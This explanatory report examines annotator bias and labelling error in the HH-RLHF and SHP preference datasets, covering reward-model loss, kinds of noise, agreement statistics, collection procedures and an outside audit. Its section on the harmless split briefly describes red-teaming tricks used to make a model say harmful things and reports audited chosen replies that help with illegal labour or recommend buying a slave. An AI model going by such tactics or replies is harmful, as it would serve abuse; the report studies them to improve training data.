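# Annotator bias and labelling error in human preference datasets: Anthropic HH-RLHF and Stanford SHP

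## What is a preference label, and when is it wrong?

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt a person judged better. The prompt, the two replies and the label make up a preference pair. Dataset files list the preferred reply as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Developers train AI language models on large collections of these pairs, using methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

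This report covers two public preference datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with early language models and chose between replies, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its labels from votes on Reddit comments.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model on example answers, then on preferences, then on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The preference stage mostly shapes style and the qualities that nobody can write a test for.

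### Why comparisons

A training algorithm needs a usable definition of a good answer, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would capture success. People can still recognise success when they see it, and the team used about an hour of human judgments on short video clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

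*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses in the obvious alternative to preference labels, which is training a model to imitate example answers. Imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym, and it copies poor examples along with good ones. In the paper's experiments on summarising Reddit posts, people preferred the output of a model trained on comparisons to the human-written summary 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

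If annotators score a reply out of seven, the score depends on what each annotator has in mind as a standard, whereas a comparison shows them another reply to judge it against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this argument and says that comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency.

Preference labels can change with the format used to collect them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies one at a time and also side by side, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons, probably because people attend to different qualities in the two settings. Side-by-side comparison is a different measurement, and this result does not show that it is more accurate.

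### From a click to a change in behaviour

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Reply A recommends six minutes and then cold water, and reply B recommends twelve minutes. The annotator clicks A.

In the HH-RLHF interface, the annotator's click also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on an eight-step scale with no midpoint. Bai and colleagues dropped every pair with the weakest preference strength and ignored strength for the rest. Each remaining label therefore records only which response the annotator preferred, and all pairs have equal weight.

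The next step is to train a reward model, which the HH-RLHF paper calls a preference model. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and reply together. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

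Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator clicked B by mistake, the label is flipped, meaning that it marks the worse reply as chosen. The loss is then −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.69 for the flipped label and 0.31 for the correct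 one. This imbalance is greater for more obvious pairs. At a score difference of 3, the gradient from a flipped label is about twenty times as large as the gradient from a correct one.

Finally, the language model writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version. Bai and colleagues ran this stage on 137,000 prompts from their dataset and 369,000 that a language model had written. The click on the egg question therefore affects answers to questions that no annotator saw, through whatever features those answers share with reply A. The shared feature might be accuracy, brevity or the mention of cold water, and the label does not record which of these led to the click.

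*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same pairs and nearly the same loss without a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly to make the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and it changes the model most on pairs where the model's current ranking contradicts the label.

### Four things that people call noise

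The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistency. At a score difference of 0.8, the lower-scoring reply should get 31% of clicks. But in the model, those clicks are all due to chance, and their probability depends only on the score difference. Real labels are wrong, or seem wrong, for at least four reasons.

The simplest labelling error is a slip. Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80, and one reply gives 12 while the other gives 15. The annotator knows the answer is 12 but hits the wrong button. Slips happen even on easy pairs, where the formula predicts almost no errors. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which makes the expected error rate at least 5% on even the most obvious pair.

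Systematic bias is error in the same direction across many pairs. For example, one reply to a question about when the Titanic sank gives only the correct year, 1912, while another gives 1913 in the middle of three polished paragraphs. Many annotators pick the second because it looks thorough. Something similar happened with HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Random slips partly cancel out over many labels, but a shared bias does not, and the reward model can learn to treat it as quality.

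Annotators also differ in values or taste. Suppose a user asks for comments on a first poem. One reply lists four weak lines, and the other praises the best image and suggests a single change. Two careful annotators may choose differently without either making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They traced over three quarters of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so not all disagreement should be treated as taste.

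The last case is a forced choice between two equally bad replies. A user asks who won a village chess tournament in 1987, and both replies make up a name. The annotator must pick one, and training favours one fabrication over the other. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the other reply; both may be wrong. Christiano's raters could instead mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair. HH-RLHF contains no ties, though dropping the weakest preferences presumably removed some near-ties.

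A single label doesn't show which of these produced it, and a large set of labels may not either. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for anonymous labels from an interface that forces a choice. If the clicks on a pair split evenly, every annotator may be wavering at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may see a tie and pick arbitrarily. All three produce the same data, so no statistical method can separate them afterwards.

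Two changes to the collection process can distinguish the causes of disagreement between annotators. Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from wavering, because annotators with firm views repeat their answers, while waverers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Letting people abstain separates wavering from ties, where an annotator finds the two responses equally good. Neither change exposes a bias that all the annotators share, since that looks the same as a sincere common preference.

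### Wrong by what standard?

A label is wrong only relative to some standard. There are four main candidates for that standard, and the same label can be correct by one and wrong by another.

The natural test for a slip is whether the annotator would take the label back on reflection. This assumes that the annotator has a considered view. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI replies and then justify their choices, but on some trials secretly replaced the chosen reply with the rejected one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other reply, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some of this is surely poor memory, because the justification page did not show the replies side by side. Still, the result casts doubt on checking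 labels by asking annotators to defend them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot. They accept that preferences are probably stable where one reply is clearly better.

Written instructions offer a firmer standard if they are specific. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI gave its annotators detailed instructions, a screening test and a chat room for questions. But annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a label could be correct at one stage and wrong at the other. Anthropic, by contrast, largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. One person may take "helpful"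 to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, without either violating the instructions.

Experts are the best judges of factual questions, such as whether the Titanic sank in 1912, but they have less authority on questions of taste, such as which comments on a poem are better. They also disagree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers who designed the summarisation task agreed with each other's labels only 73% of the time.

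A statistical argument supports treating the majority's label as correct. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. The argument fails when the annotators share a bias, and when they disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote discards the minority's preference. A majority vote also requires several labels per pair, and HH-RLHF has one crowdworker's choice for each.

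Which standard to use depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Annotators may stand in for the designers, in which case the designers can overrule them. They may be a source of evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, in which case a designer who "corrects" their labels is overriding a decision that was theirs to make. Coyne places OpenAI's project in the first group and HH-RLHF in the second. On that reading, a disagreement between an Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker does not by itself show that the crowdworker was wrong.

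### Agreement rate and kappa

Since the true label is usually unknown, researchers often measure how well judges match each other. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same label. It is easy to misread as an accuracy figure. Let the noise rate, written ε, be the share of labels that are flipped. If two annotators each have a noise rate of ε and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

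agreement rate = (1 − ε)² + ε²

With ε at 20%, they agree on 68% of pairs. They disagree on 32%, well above the error rate of either one.

The agreement rate also flatters weak judges, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.26. On the same assumption, the 73% agreement among the summarisation researchers gives a kappa of 0.46. Where annotators use a graded scale, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which are not directly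 comparable with the unweighted figures.

High agreement on either measure can come from a shared mistake as well as a shared insight. Two annotators who always pick the longer reply will agree on every pair, with a kappa of 1 if the longer reply is equally likely to appear on either side. Low kappa is a warning sign when annotators are supposed to converge on a fact or on the designers' policy. But Coyne argues that there is no reason to expect high agreement if the annotators are there to represent a public that disagrees.

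## How was HH-RLHF made, and what does it contain?

The crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF also wrote its prompts. A worker typed a message into a chat window, asking a language model for advice, a draft letter or anything else it could provide as text. The worker then saw two replies, from either one model or two, and clicked the better reply. The conversation continued from that reply with the worker's next message. Bai and colleagues say a typical conversation had about four of these comparisons.

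Each choice between two responses produced one preference pair, whose prompt is the whole conversation up to that point. Pairs from the same conversation therefore share text. At four pairs per conversation, the roughly 169,000 public pairs come from about 42,000 conversations, so they amount to fewer than 169,000 independent comparisons.

The team instructed workers on the helpful task to press a button near the middle of the scale when the replies were about equally good or bad, especially when both had serious problems. Because the team discarded every pair with the weakest preference strength, workers could keep such a pair out of the dataset, but only if they chose that strength rather than the next button along.

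### The reversed click

The harmless split came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful replies. The pop-up instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". At each turn, the worker clicked the *more* harmful reply, so the dataset files label that reply "rejected" and the other "chosen".

A chosen reply in the harmless split is therefore the one that the worker did not pick as more harmful. Later descriptions often omit this detail. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, describes the workers as choosing the more harmless reply. The difference hardly matters when one reply is clearly more harmful, because picking the worse reply leaves the better one. But when neither reply is harmful, the worker has no basis for choosing between them, and whichever one they pick, the other may enter the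 dataset as the preferred reply.

The rule also shaped the prompts, because each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful reply. By the third or fourth turn, the model had often begun to comply with the request before it wrote the two new replies. Red-teaming conversations tended to become more harmful as they went on, while helpful conversations tended to improve.

Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could push a model to behave as harmfully as possible, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. An early version had asked for the least harmful reply, but some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and then reward good behaviour, and they often made errors as a result.

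The team came to see the rule as a mistake for training purposes, because the data contain many examples of what a model should avoid but few really good answers to harmful requests. The researchers had in mind a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". They recommended that other developers have workers pick the better reply in red-teaming too.

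### Three batches and several totals

Anthropic collected the data in three batches, using better models each time. Replies in the base batch came from a 52-billion-parameter language model. Anthropic had trained it to act as though a set of exemplary conversations always preceded the user's message, a technique called context distillation. For the rejection-sampling batch, the same model wrote several candidate replies, most often 16, and a preference model trained on the base batch selected the best. Replies in the online batch came from a series of models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week for five weeks.

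Better replies were harder to tell apart. The team's final preference model matched the workers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the base batch, 70% from the rejection-sampling batch and 67% from the online batch. Two good replies are closer in quality than two mediocre ones, which would lower these figures even if the workers judged as carefully as before. The workers' choices may also have become more erratic, and it is impossible to distinguish the two explanations from the accuracy figures alone.

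For less than 10% of the online batch, or at most about 2,200 pairs, the team inferred the label from an edit instead of recording a worker's choice. Workers hired through the freelance platform Upwork could rewrite one of the two replies. The team then stored the rewritten reply as chosen and the original as rejected, assuming the edit was an improvement.

Published sizes for HH-RLHF vary widely, but most can be reconciled. The table below compares the HH-RLHF paper's rounded figures with the counts that *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method that uses the public files, reports for those files.

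| Subset | Pairs in the HH-RLHF paper | Public training pairs | Public test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Harmless, base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Harmless, rejection sampling | 2,000 | none | none |
| Helpful, online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The public release has 169,352 pairs in all. The paper's figures closely match the training files, so the figures apparently leave out the test pairs. The release does not include the 2,000 red-teaming pairs from rejection sampling.

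Other totals come from counting only part of the data or counting it differently. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives 160,000 pairs, which includes only the training files. Another figure in circulation, 91,000, probably covers only the two base subsets, which total 91,038 pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, presumably because it counts each reply separately. Two papers that report results "on HH-RLHF" may therefore have used quite different data.

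### What the files leave out

According to the notes Anthropic published with the data, each line of a file contains only a chosen and a rejected text. Each text is a full conversation, and the two normally differ only in the last reply. Users can tell where a label came from only by which file it is in, which shows whether the pair belongs to the helpful or harmless data, whether it is for training or testing, and, for helpful pairs, which of the three batches it came from.

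The files omit several things that Anthropic knew at the time of collection. They do not identify the workers, so nobody outside the company can estimate each worker's error rate or check whether a few people's habits account for a pattern in the whole dataset. They also omit preference strength, so outside researchers cannot test whether hesitant choices were wrong more often than confident ones, or give them less weight in training. The files exclude comparisons with the weakest preferences entirely, so researchers also cannot tell how often workers saw no real difference.

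The HH-RLHF files contain no repeat labels, either from a second worker or from the same worker on another day, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish a worker's inconsistency from stable disagreement between workers. Several teams have collected new labels for the old pairs, but the new annotators did not write the prompts and lack context the original workers had, such as what ingredients they had at home when they asked for a recipe.

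The files also don't record which replies a worker had edited, which model wrote each reply, or which side of the screen each reply appeared on. Without the screen positions, researchers can't check whether workers habitually clicked the left-hand option.

Anthropic did publish some of this information for a related red-teaming dataset, which includes an arbitrary ID for each worker, the platform that supplied them, the model's size and type, and the worker's own rating of how well the attack succeeded. But that dataset consists of whole transcripts and has no preference pairs.

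### The workers

Anthropic recruited most of its workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, inviting US-based workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification. Anthropic had also tried MTurk's general and international workforce, but judged the quality of their data considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the team reviewed its workforce. If that share held for the whole dataset, they supplied an average of about 6,500 labels each.

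Bai and colleagues reviewed these workers' writing rather than their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of replies. They read samples of the conversations, kept the workers whose writing was varied and sophisticated, and banned a few who produced very poor data. They did not filter workers by any direct measure of label quality, and explained that standard quality checks were hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. Their guess was reasonable, but the 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers gives it little support.

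By the end, Anthropic had about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. It regularly sent them high-priority tasks and talked to them every day on Slack, where they could raise difficult cases. A larger group of MTurk workers worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming. The helpful and harmless splits therefore differ somewhat in who made them, as well as in the instructions.

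Bai and colleagues tried to ensure that both Upwork and MTurk workers earned well above California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers charged by the hour, whereas MTurk workers were paid per task. The team observed that payment per task encouraged quicker conversations, and that hourly pay made it easier to get very high-quality ones. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of the data because they worked faster and took on more tasks.

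An anonymous survey gives some idea of who these people were.

| | General workers (115 responses) | Select workers (28 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 59% | 82% |
| Aged 55 or over | 16% | 0% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black or African American | 9% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

The survey figures cover only 28 select workers, so one person can shift a percentage by almost four points. More importantly, the survey was anonymous, so even Anthropic could not link workers' answers to their labels. The published results also don't cover politics or religion, which might well affect how someone judges a reply about immigration or Islam. A later section discusses whether workers' backgrounds affect their labels.

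### What the instructions said about honesty

Anthropic told workers on the helpful task that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. The task window linked to a longer page of instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic described an invented fare of $317 as a terrible response, and a plain admission that the model could not search the internet as a good one. In another example, Anthropic warned against a made-up statistic about households with several pets.

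The same page asked workers to fact-check specific claims and to be very suspicious of any web link, because the model very often invented websites. Bai and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers' frequent preference for replies with broken links supports this. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, so difficulty cannot explain this error. Some workers may never have opened the longer instructions, and those on MTurk received no separate pay for time spent checking.

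This makes the label hard to interpret when one reply is honest and the other is impressive. The rules favoured the honest reply, but a worker who did not check would often have been unable to identify it.

Under the instructions for the helpful task, the assistant was also supposed to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A refusal can therefore be the chosen reply in the helpful split, even though the dataset separates helpfulness from harmlessness.

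Anthropic gave workers ideas for red-teaming but did not define harm. Midway through the project, it sent the select workers a Slack message suggesting tricks, such as thanking the model for bank-robbery tips it had supposedly given the day before. It also encouraged nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, and said they could count factual inaccuracy as a kind of harm. Workers could therefore use different standards to decide which response was "more harmful", such as how racist or how inaccurate it was.

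### What people talked about

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) is the most thorough outside audit of the dataset. The helpful split makes up about 73% of the data and has very little in common with the harmless split. When the auditors used software to group conversations by topic, the only topic in both splits was the generic vocabulary of people talking to an assistant. Conversations in the helpful split were about cooking, history and holidays, and words like "oregano" and "squash" were unusually frequent. Those in the harmless split were about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, and their distinctive words were mostly slurs and words for crimes.

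Chosen and rejected replies also differ in length. In the helpful training data, chosen replies average 84.7 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected replies 76.5. The auditors did not list the harmless split separately, but their averages for the whole dataset imply about 39 tokens for chosen replies and 50 for rejected ones. Annotators thus tended to choose the longer reply in the helpful split and the shorter one in the harmless split, as one would expect if harmful answers give details and refusals are brief. A reward model trained on both splits has to learn when each pattern applies.

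The auditors also searched the prompts for 50 words that describe groups of people. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful split, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless split. These words are fairly rare, appearing in the prompts of 6,724 training pairs, or about 4%. But a model has few other examples of these words to learn from, and the auditors' training experiments, covered in a later section, suggest that the imbalance matters.

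To see what workers had taken "harmful" to mean, the auditors sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters. Nine had a recognisable theme:

- racist language
- offensive language
- sexual content
- violence
- drugs
- theft
- other illegal activities
- privacy
- harmful pranks

They called the tenth "irrelevant" because it included questions unlikely to provoke any model, such as what noises dinosaurs made. Some of these prompts may have had a purpose, since Anthropic had suggested asking nonsense questions and treating false answers as harmful. The prompts still vary widely in severity. One worker asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about sexual violence. The files have no field for severity, so a pair from either kind of conversation counts equally in training.

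### Harmful replies marked as chosen

To examine the chosen replies in the harmless split, the auditors read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random 10% of the split, about 4,200 conversations, by hand.

They counted a chosen reply as acceptable if the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Only 11.8% met this standard. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model misunderstood, repeated the question, asked for more information or produced nonsense. In one case, a user asked for a list of perverse words, and the chosen reply was a placeholder instead of a word. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because they answered the red-teaming request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group. One chosen reply offered to help a user pay an undocumented worker off the books, and then recommended buying a slave online.

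These percentages are approximate, though the problems with the labelling seem unlikely to turn 12% into a majority. The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, and most conversations had one labeller. On a recheck of 400 conversations, two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.50, which is moderate agreement. In one disputed case, the model's reply included a wish that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational. One labeller considered this harmful and the other acceptable. The totals for each category were similar in both sets, though the second set as printed adds up to 413, not 400. The split also contains some innocent questions, and the categories have no obvious place for good, ordinary answers to them.

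The 43.7% measures how bad the available replies were, a situation the auditors call an "illusion of choice". It is not a noise rate, because marking the less harmful of two harmful replies as chosen is correct. The replies were bad partly because the collection rule continued each conversation from the worse reply, and partly because the early model used often failed to understand the question.

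Problems arise when someone reads "chosen" as "good". Many training recipes first train the model to imitate the chosen replies, then use the pairs for DPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) follows this recipe on HH-RLHF, as did the auditors in their own experiments. The imitation step ignores the rejected replies, which are the only evidence that a chosen reply was just the less harmful of two bad replies. If the audit's figures are right, more than two in five of the replies the model learns to copy from the harmless split are harmful.

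Anthropic's researchers left harm undefined partly because they wanted to find out whether the training method worked, and the workers' common sense was enough for that. They also did not think that researchers alone should decide how AI systems ought to behave, and they suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a better dataset. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their data about as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller set with stricter checks.

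The first of these reasons is sound within limits, because an experiment on whether a model can learn people's preferences does not need those preferences to be right. Relative judgments are also enough for such an experiment, since a reward model only has to rank replies. The argument that relies on the crowd's judgment is weaker, because only one person judged each pair and about 20 people supplied most of the judgments. A reward model can average over similar pairs judged by different workers, but this helps less when so few workers are involved.

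The auditors mainly object to what happened afterwards, when a vague definition that served one experiment became part of a standard resource. By 2024, the dataset had over 1,000 citations and had helped train more than 200 public models. The auditors surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Bai and colleagues, and fewer than half were about safety. Most of the 100 used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Bai and colleagues expected some real tension between the two, but attributed part of it to their own rule for collecting data.

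### How researchers use it in 2026

HH-RLHF is still in regular use, mostly to test new training methods. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. The paper removes long examples and trains on 70,781 pairs, less than half of the public training data. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, used both HH-RLHF and SHP to develop a method that steers a model's internal state as it generates text, without retraining the model.

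The chosen replies now look dated. Ashrafi and colleagues asked three AI judges to compare their system's output with the dataset's preferred replies. When the system used an open model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than Anthropic's original, the judges favoured its output 74% to 86% of the time. AI judges have their own biases, but the gap is large. Some researchers now use HH-Golden, a modified version that keeps the prompts but replaces the chosen replies with better ones. Its pairs therefore no longer record the original workers' choices. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains on both versions.

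A growing use is research on labelling error itself. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* flips 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and measures how well different training methods cope. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) does something similar with the helpful split. In these experiments the stated noise rate covers only the flips that the researchers added. If the original labels already have a noise rate of ε, and researchers flip a random share p of them, the total becomes

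total noise rate = ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p

With ε at 20%, an experiment described as having 20% noise has 32%, and its "clean" baseline has 20%. Random flips also lack any systematic bias, such as a preference for responses with web links. A method that handles random flips well may still learn the mistakes the original workers shared.

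## How was SHP made, and what do its labels measure?

Stanford NLP released *SHP* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2023. It consists of questions and comments that people had already posted on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, called subreddits, where users vote comments up or down. Stanford NLP paired comments replying to the same post and inferred from the votes which one readers preferred, without having annotators compare them.

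A person who upvotes a comment approves of that comment, but may not have read the other comment in the pair. An SHP label is therefore based on two separate vote counts, and nobody knows how many people voted on both comments.

### How votes become a preference

A comment's score is 1 plus its up-votes minus its down-votes. Always treating the higher-scoring comment as the better one would favour earlier comments, which have longer to collect votes. Some projects accept this bias. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an earlier set of Reddit pairs that Anthropic labelled by number of up-votes and never released. *WorldPM* (2025) labels pairs from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange by net votes.

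SHP's creators added a condition on timing. According to Stanford's dataset card, the documentation that accompanies the files, comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. The creators left out pairs in which the higher-scoring comment appeared first, because its lead might be due to extra visibility.

Suppose a question receives four comments, at 9, 10, 11 and 12 o'clock, with final scores of 40, 5, 12 and 30. Three pairs qualify: the 11 o'clock comment is preferred to the 10 o'clock one, and the 12 o'clock comment is preferred to both. The 9 o'clock comment has the highest score but appears in no pair, because no comment came before it and no later comment scored higher. The timing rule therefore removes one bias but also excludes many good answers that arrived quickly.

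### The card's two versions of the rule

The card is inconsistent about the timing. Its introduction gives the rule above, and its definition of the "seconds_difference" field matches, since the field holds the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other and is never negative. But under "Data Selection", the card requires that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) repeats this reversed version, even though three of its four authors helped to create SHP.

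The introduction states the rule correctly. In the card's example, which DagsHub's copy shows with timestamps, the preferred comment was posted two seconds after the other. HackMD's *SHP-2* page, a copy of the card for a larger successor dataset, has a second example in which the preferred answer was posted more than six hours later. The reversed rule would have excluded both pairs and kept exactly the pairs described in the introduction as uninformative. The creators probably meant to write "no earlier than", which would allow for two comments posted in the same second.

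*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the labelling rule correctly, while Ashrafi and colleagues mention only the votes. The files contain both timestamps for each pair, so anyone who has them can check every pair against the rule.

### A worked example

In the card's example, a user of the askculinary subreddit has ten pounds of raspberries to separate into individual seeds and has been using tweezers. One comment suggests soaking them in Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. It has a score of 340. The other comment has a score of 166, and explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks. The preferred comment's score divided by the other's is the score ratio:

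score ratio = 340 / 166 = 2.05

The comments were posted two seconds apart, so neither had meaningfully more time to collect votes. The label also looks correct, since only the first comment addresses the question. The second comment's success is harder to explain. It mentions stains on "her dress", but the post doesn't mention one, so the comment presumably refers to the photograph linked in the post or to something elsewhere in the thread. Voters could see that context, but it isn't in the text a model trains on.

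The score ratio is SHP's closest measure of strength of preference, but it doesn't reflect how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 also give a ratio of 2. With no down-votes, they represent three votes against one. If readers liked the two comments equally and each vote was equally likely to go to either, the later comment would still get at least three of the four votes 31% of the time. Chance is a very poor explanation for 339 net votes against 165. Scores of 1,000 and 600 are also much stronger evidence than 4 and 2, even though their ratio is lower, at 1.67.

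### What the dataset contains

SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, with 348,718 for training and the rest split almost equally between validation and testing. The largest subreddit is askengineers, with 62,888 pairs, and the smallest is asksocialscience, with 3,041. Cooking and baking together make up a quarter of the data. The asksciencefiction subreddit, where people discuss how fictional worlds work, has more pairs than askphysics and askscience combined.

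The creators chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask something, where people value answers for being helpful, and where answers need some objective basis. They then applied these filters:

- The post is a text post from before 2023, unedited and not marked as adult content.
- The post has a score of at least 10, and each comment has a score of at least 2.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who asked the question.
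- The post does not come from a moderator or a deleted account.

Excluding comments by the person who asked the question removes replies such as thanks and clarifications. The score threshold for comments is low, and a pair can enter the dataset with scores one vote apart, such as 3 and 2.

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts. The creators started with those and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each, collecting up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Popular questions are therefore overrepresented. A popular post probably also draws votes from people who rarely visit the subreddit and know little about its subject, though the files contain no voter information to confirm this.

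The same comment can appear in many pairs. SHP includes at most 50 comments per post, which allows up to 1,225 pairs per post and up to 49 per comment. Few posts come close to these limits, since every pair must also meet the timing rule. But if a late joke gets 300 undeserved votes, it becomes the preferred reply to every earlier comment with a lower score. One misleading score can therefore flip dozens of labels, whereas a mistake by an HH-RLHF worker affects one pair. SHP keeps all the pairs from a post in the same split, so test comments don't appear in the training set.

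Stanford NLP released *SHP-2* in July 2023, inferring preferences in the same way as for SHP. It has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums.

### Votes that attract more votes

SHP's creators intend the label to show which comment is more helpful, but Reddit voters weren't told to judge helpfulness, and they could usually see how others had voted.

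Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of visible scores with a randomised experiment. It covered 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed social news site, which MIT News describes as similar to Reddit. As soon as a comment appeared, the researchers gave it an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither. Observatório da Imprensa reported 4,049 artificial up-votes and 1,942 artificial down-votes.

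The next person to view a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and such comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also prompted other users to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out. The up-vote effect appeared in politics, culture and business but not in economics, IT or general news.

The artificial votes seem to have changed at least some people's opinion of the comment, because the share of up-votes rose within groups of similar users. In a summary of the study on his website, Taylor reports little evidence that the votes worked by drawing in people who were already inclined to be positive. The change in opinion is a problem for SHP because it means the score partly causes the preference it is supposed to measure.

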